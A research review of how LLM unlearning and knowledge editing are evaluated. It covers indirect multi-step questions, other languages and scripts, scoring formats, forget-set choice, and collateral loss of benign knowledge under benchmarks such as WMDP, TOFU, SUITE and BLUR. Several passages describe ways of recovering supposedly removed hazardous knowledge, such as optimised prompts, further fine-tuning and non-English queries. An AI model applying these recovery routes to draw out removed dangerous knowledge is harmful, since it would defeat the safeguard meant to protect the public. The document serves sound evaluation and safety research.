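Most forgetting tests use direct questions about a fact. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) also used indirect ones. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the people in RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge about real, famous individuals. Before unlearning, they asked the model about a person such as Stephen King, then about the books and characters in its answers, and stored everything as a graph of linked facts.

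Questions drawn from the graph take different numbers of steps to answer. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" takes one step, while "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" takes two, because the model must first identify the book from the character. Shah and colleagues applied twelve unlearning methods and sampled 100 questions for each number of steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

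| Model | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 |
| Best method (logit difference) | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 |
| NPO with a retaining loss | 16.3 | 24.8 | 31.9 |
| Worst method (task vectors) | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 |
| Average of all twelve | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 |

Accuracy rose with question length for all twelve methods, even though the original model did worse on longer questions. After unlearning, models kept about 20% of the original's accuracy on one-step questions and about 40% on three-step questions.

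Shah and colleagues examined which layers the model uses to answer questions. With a direct question, it mostly identifies the answer in its middle layers. With a two-step question, it identifies the book somewhere in layers 1 to 11 and the author in layers 12 to 32. Unlearning may therefore disrupt the usual route to a fact but leave another intact, though they offer this only as a possible explanation.

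Rewording a question matters much less than changing the route to the answer. When Shah and colleagues replaced the intermediate names in two-step questions with aliases, average accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) compared original and reworded questions across several unlearning methods and found differences of -3.7 to +1.6 points in accuracy on the forgotten facts. Retained facts were more sensitive to wording, with gaps of up to 20.7 points. In *OFMU* (2025), which introduces an unlearning method of that name, Asif and Amiri found a similar order on TOFU, where all six methods they tested got lower forgetting scores on multi-step questions than on paraphrases.

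The graph method only works if the model generates long answers about the subject before unlearning. This is easy to achieve with Stephen King, but Shah and colleagues concede that it is much harder with the expert knowledge in WMDP. Their results therefore don't show whether indirect questions reveal hazardous knowledge to the same degree.

### Other languages and scripts

If a developer writes the forget set and the tests only in English, the forgetting score leaves out every other language. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that unlearning in one language often causes partial forgetting in others, and that unlearning in several languages at once gives higher forget quality.

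Whether a model appears to have forgotten something can depend on the language and script used to test it. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a model unlearned in English met TOFU's criterion for forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi written in its own script. Testing only romanised Hindi would have missed this failure. Unlearning in Hindi worked in Hindi but didn't carry over consistently to the other languages.

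Low scores in a foreign language can also make a model seem to have forgotten more than it has. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) reports that after English-only unlearning, Llama 2 forgot less in other languages than in English. Qwen2's scores fell to nearly zero in most languages, but the model had begun to confuse languages. The usual metrics compare an answer with a reference text, so a correct answer in the wrong language can score zero.

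For the same reason, the language a model is asked to answer in affects how much retained knowledge a test finds. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* found that models revealed more supposedly forgotten knowledge when they could answer in the language of the question than when they had to switch. Asif and Amiri tested other languages by asking questions in them and requesting answers in English, so they may have missed some knowledge their models retained.

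Newer test sets make these comparisons easier. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) translates TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and keeps the same authors to forget in each language. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) uses ten languages and excludes some from both training and unlearning to see how far forgetting spreads on its own.

### Multiple choice against free text

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much WMDP results depend on scoring only the answer letter. In the paper, an unlearned model answered the WMDP biology questions with the help of a prompt that software had optimised to draw out forgotten answers. The model got 53.9% right when scored by letter, but 26.3% when scored by the text it wrote. The two scores also have different baselines, because guessing earns close to nothing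 when the model has to write the answer itself.

The answer format can even change which unlearning method looks better. Feng and colleagues compared the original Zephyr-7B with versions unlearned by RMU and NPO, on 100 questions from each WMDP subject, and counted how often a short optimised prompt could produce the right answer. Both methods lowered the success rate slightly when the right letter only had to rank above the other three, and a lot when it had to rank above every other token in the vocabulary. An unlearned model may rank a token that isn't an answer letter first and still rank the right letter above the other three. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU mostly lowered the success rate, while NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

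### Which data the tester chooses to forget

All these results use a fixed forget set. Researchers usually draw it at random and often report results for only one draw. Asif and Amiri repeated a TOFU experiment with five random forget sets, each covering 5% of the data, and reported the mean forgetting score with its standard deviation. NPO got 0.38 ± 0.05 and gradient difference 0.33 ± 0.06, and they note that these two in particular can swap ranks from one draw to the next. If the two scores varied independently and followed a normal distribution, gradient difference would rank above NPO in about a quarter of draws. Under the same assumptions, their own method, OFMU (0.41 ± 0.03), would rank below SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO (0.39 ± 0.04), in about a third of draws.

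Part of the spread may come from the training run, because Asif and Amiri ran each forget set with a single random seed. The scores also can't be on the same scale as those in the paper's main table, because gradient ascent has a forget quality of 0.26 here and about $10^{-119}$ in that table for the same task.

Unlearning also works better on some items in a forget set than on others. Asif and Amiri compared each unlearned model's internal representations with those of a model retrained without the forgotten data, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Of the six methods, gradient ascent scored highest on easy items (0.95), which the original model had not been confident about, but lowest on hard items (0.60). RMU scored 0.88 on easy items and 0.72 on hard ones. A forget set made up mostly of easy items would therefore favour gradient ascent.

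Random forget sets also usually miss rare data. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, illustrate this with phone numbers in the Enron emails. The Houston area code, 713, appears 135,307 times, while the Allentown code, 484, appears once. A random forget set of 1% of the data would include the 484 number about one time in a hundred. "Minority" here means any rare value in the data, whether or not it relates to a demographic group.

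Wei and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B on the emails and made three forget sets of equal size. The first was random. The second had the same emails as the first, with only the area code changed to the rarest one, so that any difference in the result must come from the code. The third held real emails with the rarest codes. After unlearning, they ran membership inference and measured privacy leakage as

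$$\text{PL} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

The AUC measures how well the attack tells forgotten emails from ones the model never saw. If it is 0.5 for a model retrained without the emails and 0.6 for the unlearned model, the leakage is 0.2. A negative value means the method has overshot and made the model abnormally bad at predicting the emails.

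Seven unlearning methods, three attacks and two rare forget sets give 42 comparisons with the random set for each model. On GPT-2, leakage was higher for the rare data in all 42, and at least 20% higher in 38. On Llama-2, leakage was smaller for the rare data in 12 of the 42, and in 11 of those 12 the method had overshot on the random set, giving a negative value. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the largest leakage among the three forget sets.

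Much of the gap existed before any unlearning. Under one attack, the original GPT-2 model had a leakage of 0.190 on the random emails, 0.283 on the same emails with the rare area code, and 0.340 on the emails that really contained that code. Combining gradient ascent with further training on the retained data only lowered these to 0.183, 0.271 and 0.327. Models memorise unusual data more strongly, and the person with the rare area code stays more exposed after asking for deletion.

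### Whether the test puts the knowledge back

Some researchers test for residual capability by training the unlearned model a little further or steering its internal activations, which often brings back much of the removed knowledge. Feng and colleagues object that such a test may teach the model knowledge that researchers then count as retained.

Researchers fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly, although it couldn't have known anything about them. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess. A higher score after further training is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge had survived unlearning.

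Optimised prompts raise the same worry, and Feng and colleagues do a rough calculation. The WMDP biology test has just under 1,300 four-choice questions, and specifying each answer takes two bits. Specifying 55% of the answers would then take about $1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430$ bits, and a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500. The real requirement is lower, because a prompt that supplied 40% of the answers would let the model score about 55% by guessing the rest, and 40% of the answers come to 1,040 bits.

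Feng and colleagues tested whether a prompt with room for the answers could contain them. They trained a small Llama model on the test until it had memorised the answers, then used that copy to optimise a prompt. The prompt raised the accuracy of the ordinary model, which had not been trained on the test, from 39.9% to 53.8%. This shows that a prompt can carry answers from one model to another, but not how often that happens in real tests, which don't normally start from a model that has memorised the answers.

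The objection applies to the 53.9% that Feng and colleagues measured by letter, which can't count as retained knowledge. It also applies to two of the seven metrics in *The Erasure Illusion*, one that uses optimised prompts and one that alters the model's weights. Without those two, results on the new sentences and the forget set still disagree in 52 of the remaining 90 comparisons (58%), so the main result holds.

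UNCD, the multi-step questions and the language tests avoid this problem because they use ordinary questions and don't modify the unlearned model. A multi-step question also gives away no more than a direct one. For example, one names Jack Torrance but leaves out the title of the book.

A model can also answer correctly by guessing. Comparing it with a reference model that never had the knowledge helps control for this, because any pattern that helps with guessing should help both models. Wei and colleagues retrained such a model, and TOFU's forget quality also relies on one. UNCD and the multi-step questions have no such reference, and nobody is going to retrain Llama on data that excludes Stephen King. Some of the 33.9% on three-step questions may therefore be correct guesses.

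## Benign knowledge lost behind a stable general score

The paper that introduced WMDP contained evidence that a model can lose more than the targeted knowledge while its average score on a general test such as MMLU barely moves. Developers usually check for collateral damage with such a test, and they tend to conclude from a stable average that the model has lost only what they targeted.

### Two subjects hidden in the MMLU average

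Li and colleagues used CUT, an early version of RMU, to remove biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge from two models. Besides the MMLU average, they reported accuracy on four subjects close to the removed material.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B before | After | Yi-34B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
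| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| All 57 subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

Zephyr's virology score dropped to the level of guessing. That drop accounts for only about a third of a point of the 1.5-point fall in its average. Its college biology score hardly changed, so the damage was narrow.

The computer security score of the larger model, Yi-34B, fell by 38 points, compared with 13 for Zephyr. Most of the other experiments on this question use models with three to nine billion weights, so the result for Yi, which has 34 billion, is the best available hint about larger models. It covers only one model, but it gives no reason to think that the problem shrinks with size.

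Li and colleagues also tried removing ordinary school and university subjects. When they targeted international and professional law, accuracy on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. Removing economics lowered econometrics accuracy from 45.6% to 36.8%. Removing physics lowered mathematics accuracy by only 1.1 points, but Zephyr's initial score there was 34.6%, already close to the guessing level.

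The early researchers examined the scores behind the average and wrote in their paper that their method "unlearns too much". In a public summary, Li and colleagues described MMLU accuracy as "nearly untouched". Later papers such as *EvoMU* (2026) and *ICCU* (2026) returned to the overall average, and *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes MMLU as a sanity check.

### Searching for questions the model can no longer answer

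Even a full table of MMLU subjects shows only losses that MMLU's questions happen to touch. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, wrote new questions for each unlearned model instead. They call a prompt a knowledge hole if it meets four conditions:

1. It is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
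4. The forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it.

The last condition is there to separate unintended losses from intended ones.

Ko and colleagues examined four unlearned models, all with about seven billion weights. One was the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had released after removing hazardous biology knowledge with RMU. Ko and colleagues made the other three by training Mistral-7B-Instruct to forget 50 harmful samples about drugs, weapons and banned substances. They used NPO with a retaining loss for one, gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model for another, and LLMU for the third. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on retained data and on random, mismatched answers to the harmful prompts. They stopped each run when a classifier no longer flagged any of the model's answers to the harmful prompts.

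They then made two sets of test prompts. For the adjacent set, a language model picked keywords from each item in the forget set and wrote harmless questions around them. If an item explained how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, the question might be about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. Five keywords from each of 200 biology texts gave 1,000 prompts for RMU, and four from each of the 50 harmful samples gave 200 for the other methods.

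For the second set, Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for failures. They trained another language model, Llama-2-7B, to turn seed prompts into new questions. The unlearned model answered each question $q$ with a response $r$, and GPT-4o mini scored the pair:

$$J(q,r) = V(q)\left[10\,G(r) + (1 - G(r))\,c(q,r)\right]$$

$V$ is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, and $G$ is 1 if the response is gibberish. $c$ scores any other response from 0 to 9, with higher scores for worse answers. The searching model therefore received the highest reward for valid questions that produced gibberish. It also received a bonus for variety, since otherwise it could have kept repeating one successful question. Ko and colleagues kept every prompt that scored 10 at any point during training.

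GPT-4o mini then filtered both sets, removing invalid prompts and any whose answer a text in the forget set might support. For RMU, this reduced the adjacent prompts from 1,000 to 105 and the searched prompts from 1,627 to 359. The filter removed so many prompts because the biology forget set consists of research papers, which contain many harmless facts. Harmless questions that those papers answer are excluded, so the experiment misses some of the benign knowledge that RMU may have destroyed.

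Finally, they dropped near-duplicates from the searched prompts and picked subsets about as varied as the adjacent set. This left 75 searched prompts for RMU and 300 to 350 for each of the other methods. Those other methods shared the same 161 adjacent prompts. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where a 1 usually means an incomplete or unintelligible reply.

| Method | Adjacent: mean score | Adjacent: share scoring 1 after | Searched: mean score | Searched: share scoring 1 after | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
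|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.85 → 4.50 | 45.7% | 7.75 → 1.04 | 98.7% | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.26 → 6.96 |
| NPO | 7.26 → 3.66 | 31.7% | 6.22 → 1.19 | 82.3% | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.70 → 6.04 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 7.26 → 2.26 | 75.2% | 6.10 → 1.13 | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.70 → 5.49 |
| LLMU | 7.26 → 3.45 | 38.5% | 5.88 → 1.13 | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.70 → 5.08 |

RMU is the clearest case of a stable score hiding a loss. Its MMLU score fell by 1.1 points and its MT-Bench score by 0.3, yet it gave worthless answers to 48 of the 105 adjacent questions, compared with none for the original model. The damage from LLMU and gradient ascent was visible in the general scores. Both lost more than a point on MT-Bench, and LLMU also lost almost 11 points on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

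Some of the failed answers were incoherent. When Ko and colleagues asked how virology relates to molecular biology and medicine, the RMU model output fragments of words. When they asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the gradient ascent model repeated the word "here".

The failures that the search found for RMU were close to the target, mostly in virology, vaccines and diagnostics. The MMLU virology score would have given good reason to expect them. For the other three methods, the search also found failures about cooking, folklore and entertainment. MMLU has no subjects for cooking or folklore, so a breakdown by subject would have been much less help.

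### Why 98.7% is not a failure rate

The 98.7% in the table is the share of prompts, 74 of 75, that got the lowest score when tested again. Ko and colleagues rewarded the search for finding gibberish and kept only the prompts that had produced it, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the RMU model fails. It does show that such failures exist, that a search can find them, and that they are repeatable.

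We can estimate how common failures are only from questions chosen without looking at the unlearned model's answers. The adjacent prompts were chosen this way, so 45.7% is a reasonable estimate for harmless questions built from these keywords, give or take about ten points because there are so few prompts. The experiment has no data on how often real users ask such questions.

A smaller problem is that the filter for the searched prompts checks the first and fourth conditions but not the second, that the original model answered well. Mistral averaged only about 6 out of 10 on its searched prompts before unlearning, so some of those answers were already mediocre.

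The size of the damage also varies between training runs. Ko and colleagues repeated the LLMU experiment three times, training all the weights instead of a LoRA correction. The mean score on adjacent prompts fell from about 7.3 to 5.2, with a standard deviation of 2.05. The mean MT-Bench score barely changed, from 6.70 to 6.62. Three grading models gave similar results.

They report that the fall is statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.016. Treating nine sets of answers as independent gives those values, but the sets came from only three unlearned models, three from each. Treating the three models as the sample gives a p-value above 0.2. The rerun is therefore good evidence that full training can cause the same damage, but weak evidence about how much damage to expect from any one run.

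### Two attempts at repair

If a developer knows which questions the model gets wrong, the obvious fix is to teach it the answers again. Ko and colleagues tried this in two ways on the LLMU model.

In the first, they fine-tuned the unlearned model on the failed prompts. Ordinary training on the answers raised the mean adjacent score from 3.45 to 7.49, but the model now gave harmful answers to 10% of the prompts it was supposed to have forgotten. When they instead trained it to match the original model's output probabilities, it gave harmful answers to 90% of those prompts. This is unsurprising because matching the original model on harmless questions also moves the weights back towards those of a model that could give the harmful answers.

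In the second, they put failed prompts into the retain set, replacing most of its 817 TruthfulQA questions with 600 searched prompts and 100 adjacent ones. They then ran unlearning again until the harmful answers were gone, searched the new model for new failures, and repeated the cycle.

| Round | Harmful answers | Adjacent prompts, mean score | Newly searched prompts, mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
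| Before repair | 0% | 3.45 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0% | 6.15 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0% | 2.45 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0% | 4.66 | 1.09 |

The protection was weak even for the prompts in the retain set. After the first round, the mean score on the 600 searched prompts had risen only from 1.11 to 2.25. New failures also appeared, and Ko and colleagues suggest that any further weight updates meant to erase knowledge can damage other abilities. The retaining loss covers only the examples it is given, and each new example replaced an old one, so the forgetting loss could still cause damage elsewhere.

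The last column is weak evidence of whether the repairs helped, though. Each round's search looked for failures in the new model, so the score would be close to 1 whether the model failed on a tenth of all harmless questions or on one in ten thousand. The adjacent score is more informative. It fell from 6.15 to 2.45 and then rose to 4.66, although 100 of the 161 adjacent prompts were in the retain set every time. The repair is evidently unstable, even on questions the model was trained on.

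### How damage falls with distance

Ko and colleagues found failures both near the forget set and far from it, but their experiment doesn't measure how the damage changes in between. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, measured this with Wikipedia text. They grouped passages into ten topics and made ten forget sets from each topic, for a total of 100, with 50 passages in each. They unlearned each set separately from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the tokens to be forgotten.

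For each run, they divided the model's perplexity after unlearning by its perplexity before. With gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic, and 2.4-fold on the other nine topics. The average increase followed this order in all six combinations of model and method. NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity much less, by factors of 1.05 to 1.65 even on the forget set.

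Perplexity exaggerates the loss of usable knowledge. Su and colleagues also gave the Llama models unlearned by gradient ascent a multiple-choice quiz on the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on the other topics. The order is the same as with perplexity, but the last two drops are close. The models still correctly answered 52.1% of the questions about passages they were supposed to forget, so the unlearning worked poorly and had widespread side effects. A general average has a fair chance of detecting damage spread this evenly, but it is much worse at detecting the kind RMU caused.

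Su and colleagues then asked whether a developer could predict the damage before unlearning anything. For a forget set $f$ and an evaluation set $e$, they define the damage ratio as

$$\rho_{f,e} = \frac{\log\left(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\right)}{\log\left(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\right)}$$

A ratio of 0 means that performance on the evaluation set did not drop, and 1 means that it dropped as much as on the target. For gradient ascent on Llama, the ratio calculated from the averages is about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for the others.

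They trained simple regression models to predict this ratio from 80 features of the two sets of text, such as length, vocabulary and similarity in meaning. On topics left out of the training, the best predictor for each combination of model and method explained between 53% and 87% of the variation. The most useful feature was the distance between the two sets' average embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). The damage was smaller when the sets were farther apart. Features that compare the two sets mattered more than features of either one alone, so the risk of unlearning a forget set depends on which other knowledge is being considered.

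It is unclear how well the predictor ranks the risks, because the paper's figures conflict. For UNDIAL on left-out topics, Su and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 across both models in one place and 0.59 for Llama in another. A value of 1 would mean a perfect ranking. The method also takes more computation than predicting damage "before unlearning" suggests, since they trained the predictor on the results of 90 completed unlearning runs. It would suit a company that handles many removal requests on the same model better than one planning a single removal.

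### Where to draw the boundary

Distance is a rough guide, because the most closely related facts are often the ones a developer most wants to keep. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) say that a model that must forget the Challenger disaster of 1986 should still know when the space shuttle Challenger first flew. They built a dataset called SUITE to make such decisions explicit.

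SUITE has four topics to forget: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts to remove and a large set of questions the model should still be able to answer, sorted into 16 tiers from most to least closely related to the topic. The closest tier covers the same person or thing, such as Challenger's first flight. Later tiers cover similar subjects, like the Columbia disaster, and then other accidents and space missions.

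Other retain questions resemble the target only on the surface. One group has similar phrasing to the target ("How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100 metres?"), and another shares a word with it ("How deep is the Challenger Deep?"). The rest are general-knowledge questions.

Peleg and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-3B on a narrower dataset, modelled on earlier work, that left out the closest tier and the look-alike questions. Accuracy on general knowledge stayed within two points of the original 86% for five of the six methods. On the closest tier, accuracy fell from 44% to zero for four of the methods and to 16% or less for the other two, so the models lost knowledge of the shuttle as well as the disaster.

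Some models had learned to react to the name alone. The RMU model broke down whenever it was given the capitalised word "Challenger", even in a question about which letter of the word appears twice, but it worked normally when "challenger" was in lower case.

Training on the full SUITE data greatly helped most methods. With gradient difference, accuracy over all the retain questions fell from 51.1% to 23.8% after training on the narrower dataset, but only to 45.2% with SUITE, and the model also revealed fewer of the facts it was supposed to forget. NPO was an exception, with retention about a point lower than with the narrower dataset. RMU retained more, but at least one form of question still drew out every fact the model was supposed to forget.

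Improving the data didn't make the general average more informative. Peleg and colleagues next had the models forget all four topics one after another. They compared standard methods with PDU, which treats retention as a constraint, and with JensUn and their own JensUn++, which train the model towards a refusal. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with MMLU measured on 2,000 of its questions.

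| | Llama 3B: closest tier | Llama 3B: tiers 11–15 | Llama 3B: MMLU | Ministral 3B: closest tier | Ministral 3B: tiers 11–15 | Ministral 3B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.0 | 57.2 | 58.0 | 38.7 | 58.8 | 65.3 |
| Gradient difference | 17.3 | 47.0 | 57.2 | 12.0 | 38.6 | 65.6 |
| NPO | 24.0 | 45.4 | 58.2 | 25.3 | 44.2 | 66.0 |
| PDU | 30.7 | 56.4 | 58.5 | 18.7 | 42.6 | 67.0 |
| JensUn | 25.3 | 53.0 | 58.9 | 24.0 | 49.6 | 64.1 |
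| JensUn++ | 38.7 | 54.6 | 57.8 | 29.3 | 53.0 | 64.5 |

No MMLU score changed by more than 1.7 points, and six of the ten rose. Scores on the closest tier fell by 5 to 27 points. PDU on Ministral had the best MMLU score in the table but lost 20 points on the closest tier.

Damage doesn't always decline steadily with distance here. On Ministral, gradient difference lowered scores by 14 points on tiers 1 to 10 but by 20 points on the more distant tiers 11 to 15, probably because the retain set used in training included questions from tiers 0 to 10 and none from tiers 11 to 15. This result fits Peleg and colleagues' argument that the retain set in effect defines what a model forgets. The contrast with MMLU may also be partly due to format, since the model has to write an answer to the SUITE questions but only pick a letter on MMLU.

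On Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model tested, JensUn++ lost 2.7 points on the closest tier, less than on either of the smaller models. But JensUn++ was the best method, and commercial systems are much larger than Qwen3.5-9B.

### Questions that fall on both sides

Some questions involve both knowledge a developer wants to remove and knowledge it wants to keep. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. The question is medical, but Botox is botulinum toxin, which can also serve as a bioweapon. If a developer has removed knowledge of bioweapons, it isn't obvious how the model should answer.

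Their benchmark, BLUR, tests simpler kinds of overlap. In one test, Hu and colleagues combined a question from the forget set with a harmless one in the same prompt, such as a question about a norovirus experiment followed by one about Euler's theorem. They then measured how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question, asked alone, appeared in the unlearned model's reply. For Zephyr-7B after gradient ascent on the WMDP texts, this overlap was 0.23 when the harmless question was asked alone and 0.06 when it was combined with a forget-set question. The overlap fell similarly for other methods and datasets, usually by a factor of two or more.

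Part of that fall may come from the combined prompts rather than from unlearning, because a model answering two questions at once has less room for each. Hu and colleagues don't report the original model's overlap on the combined prompts. In one of their examples, even the original model gives a different and worse account of Euler's theorem when it has to answer both questions.

Their other, cleaner test replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with a term from the forget set. In one algebra question, the option "2" became "Mpro", the name of a viral protein. The correct answer stays the same, and the new option should be easier to reject. Accuracy changed by less than two points, and mostly rose, for gradient ascent, NPO and another unlearning method, SCRUB. For RMU, it fell from 61.0% to 49.7%.

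Like the capitalised "Challenger" example, this suggests that RMU reacts to vocabulary more than to meaning. RMU had the highest ordinary MMLU score of the methods in this test, partly because few MMLU questions contain the words that trigger it. A user who pastes in a biology abstract and asks for help with the statistics would see much worse performance than that score implies.

### Whether the loss is an acceptable price

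A developer might accept these losses for the sake of safety, reasoning that poor answers to virology homework matter less than the risk that a surviving answer could help somebody start an epidemic. Li and colleagues built part of this reasoning into WMDP. They distinguish general biology, which a model should keep, from directly dangerous knowledge, such as a recipe for smallpox. Expert virology lies in between, and they remove it because the dangerous knowledge depends on it.

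They also propose structured access for people who need the removed knowledge. The public would use the unlearned model, while approved virologists and security professionals would use the original after the company has checked who they are.

This defence works best for knowledge with few peaceful uses. Li and colleagues suggest the history of bioweapons programmes as an example. They are more cautious about cybersecurity, where defenders need most of what attackers know, and they decided against unlearning chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would exceed the harm to the model.

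This is a poor defence of most of the losses described above. Li and colleagues themselves call the lost MMLU material introductory, so a model should keep it. Removing a model's ability to recognise edible mushrooms doesn't make anyone safer. Structured access wouldn't help much either, because a nurse or a student is unlikely to apply for special permission to ask about vaccines, and may not realise that the model has lost anything.

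Unlearning also offers less protection when a company publishes the model's weights. Li and colleagues found that further training on cybersecurity text restored the hazardous knowledge CUT had removed. A determined attacker could recover that knowledge, while ordinary users would still lack the harmless knowledge lost with it.

The amount of benign knowledge lost also depends on the training data. When trained on SUITE, JensUn forgot all 25 Challenger facts and retained more benign knowledge than when trained on the narrower data, where it forgot fewer of those facts. Some of JensUn's benign loss on the narrower data was therefore unnecessary for forgetting the Challenger facts.

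In other cases, removing the last harmful answers also damages benign knowledge, and a developer has to decide when to stop. After 600 steps of LLMU, Ko and colleagues' model still gave harmful answers to 2 of the 50 prompts, and its mean score on adjacent questions was 7.0, close to the original 7.3. By step 740 it gave no harmful answers, but its adjacent score had fallen to 3.4. The extra 140 steps may have been worth it if those two answers explained how to build a weapon, but almost certainly weren't if they were tips on misusing cough syrup.

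## Side effects of model editing that the usual scores miss

Model editing changes one fact at a time instead of removing a whole subject, but it can still cause damage. Keeping a model up to date takes hundreds or thousands of edits, and each one alters weights that many other facts share. Editing papers check for damage mainly by measuring locality, the share of unrelated answers that stay the same, and researchers have had to make that test harder several times.

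### How the tests grew

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, a predecessor of MEMIT that edits a single layer, and CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts to write into a model. For each edit, CounterFact lists related subjects that share the original answer. If an edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the tester checks that the model still prefers French to English as Montesquieu's mother tongue.

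This test was too easy. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) put the edited statement before each question, so a prompt about Montesquieu now opened with the claim about Darrieux. After single MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the model preferred the right answer on 82% of the old prompts but only 40% of the new ones. The longer prompt explains part of that drop, because the unedited model also fell, from 83% to 63%. Editing therefore lowered the score by one point on the old test and by 23 points on the new one. The new test also reversed the ranking of MEMIT and a simple fine-tuning baseline, which scored slightly below MEMIT on the old test but 14 points above it on the new one.

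In 2024 Cohen and colleagues added a benchmark for ripple effects, the other facts that should change along with the edited one. If an edit gives somebody a new brother, the brother should also gain a sibling. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, ran this benchmark on two ordinary language models as a baseline. With MEMIT on Qwen2.5, 99 of 100 edits succeeded, but the model got only 6% of the logical consequences right.

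*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) credits Gu and colleagues (2024) with finding that edits can also harm general abilities such as reasoning and question answering. Many editing papers now report a few general benchmarks next to the three editing scores.

### Choosing between memory and a document

All these tests check a model's answers. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested how an edited model chooses between its stored knowledge and the contents of a document. Deployed systems often face this choice because search tools add documents to the prompt, some of them outdated or false.

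Anand made 1,000 edits in a row to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using facts from CounterFact. The test questions were about subjects Anand hadn't edited. Of 500 candidates, Anand kept the 174 that the original model answered correctly and confidently with three prompt templates. Each question came with four passages. One agreed with the model's answer, one reported a genuine update, one made a plain false claim, and one backed the false claim with an authority it didn't have.

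Suppose the model remembers that a museum is in Lyon, and a passage places it in Turin. For a question $q$ and passage $c$, Anand computed the log-odds of the two answers:

$$M = \log \frac{P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q,c)}{P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q,c)}$$

Here $y_{\text{mem}}$ is the remembered answer (Lyon) and $y_{\text{alt}}$ is the rival (Turin). If the model gives Turin a probability of 0.6 and Lyon 0.2, then $M = \log 3 \approx 1.1$, which means the model favors the passage's answer. Anand sets the sign so that a positive score always means the model follows the passage, then compares scores for the same question and passage before and after editing.

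The average change in this score is a poor summary because opposite changes cancel out. Suppose one question has a score of −5, meaning the model favors its memory, and another has a score of +5, meaning it favors the passage, each at odds of about 150 to 1. If editing shrinks the scores to −1 and +1, the average change is zero, even though the odds on both questions have fallen to less than 3 to 1.

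Something similar happened in Anand's pilot, where the mean score on plain false claims moved by −2.70 and the median by −6.06, because some facts moved a long way in the opposite direction. The mean shifted towards memory, yet the model favoured the passage on more questions than before, so two reasonable summaries gave opposite impressions. The standard deviation fell from 12.08 to 5.56. Training each edit towards some other fact's answer narrowed the spread just as much after 100 edits, so the narrowing was probably a by-product of heavy fine-tuning. These pilot figures match an aggressive LoRA setting that Anand later dropped from the main results, which come from a gentler LoRA setting and from MEMIT.

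### The risk-coverage curve

A narrower spread can be harmless. If editing had halved every score, the model would still make the same decisions, in the same order of confidence. So Anand also checked whether the model's confidence still separated its good decisions from its bad ones.

A system can answer only when the model is confident and pass everything else to a person. To do this, it ranks decisions by the absolute value of the score and handles only those at the top. Coverage is the share of decisions it handles, and risk is the error rate within that share. The area under the risk-coverage curve is roughly the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

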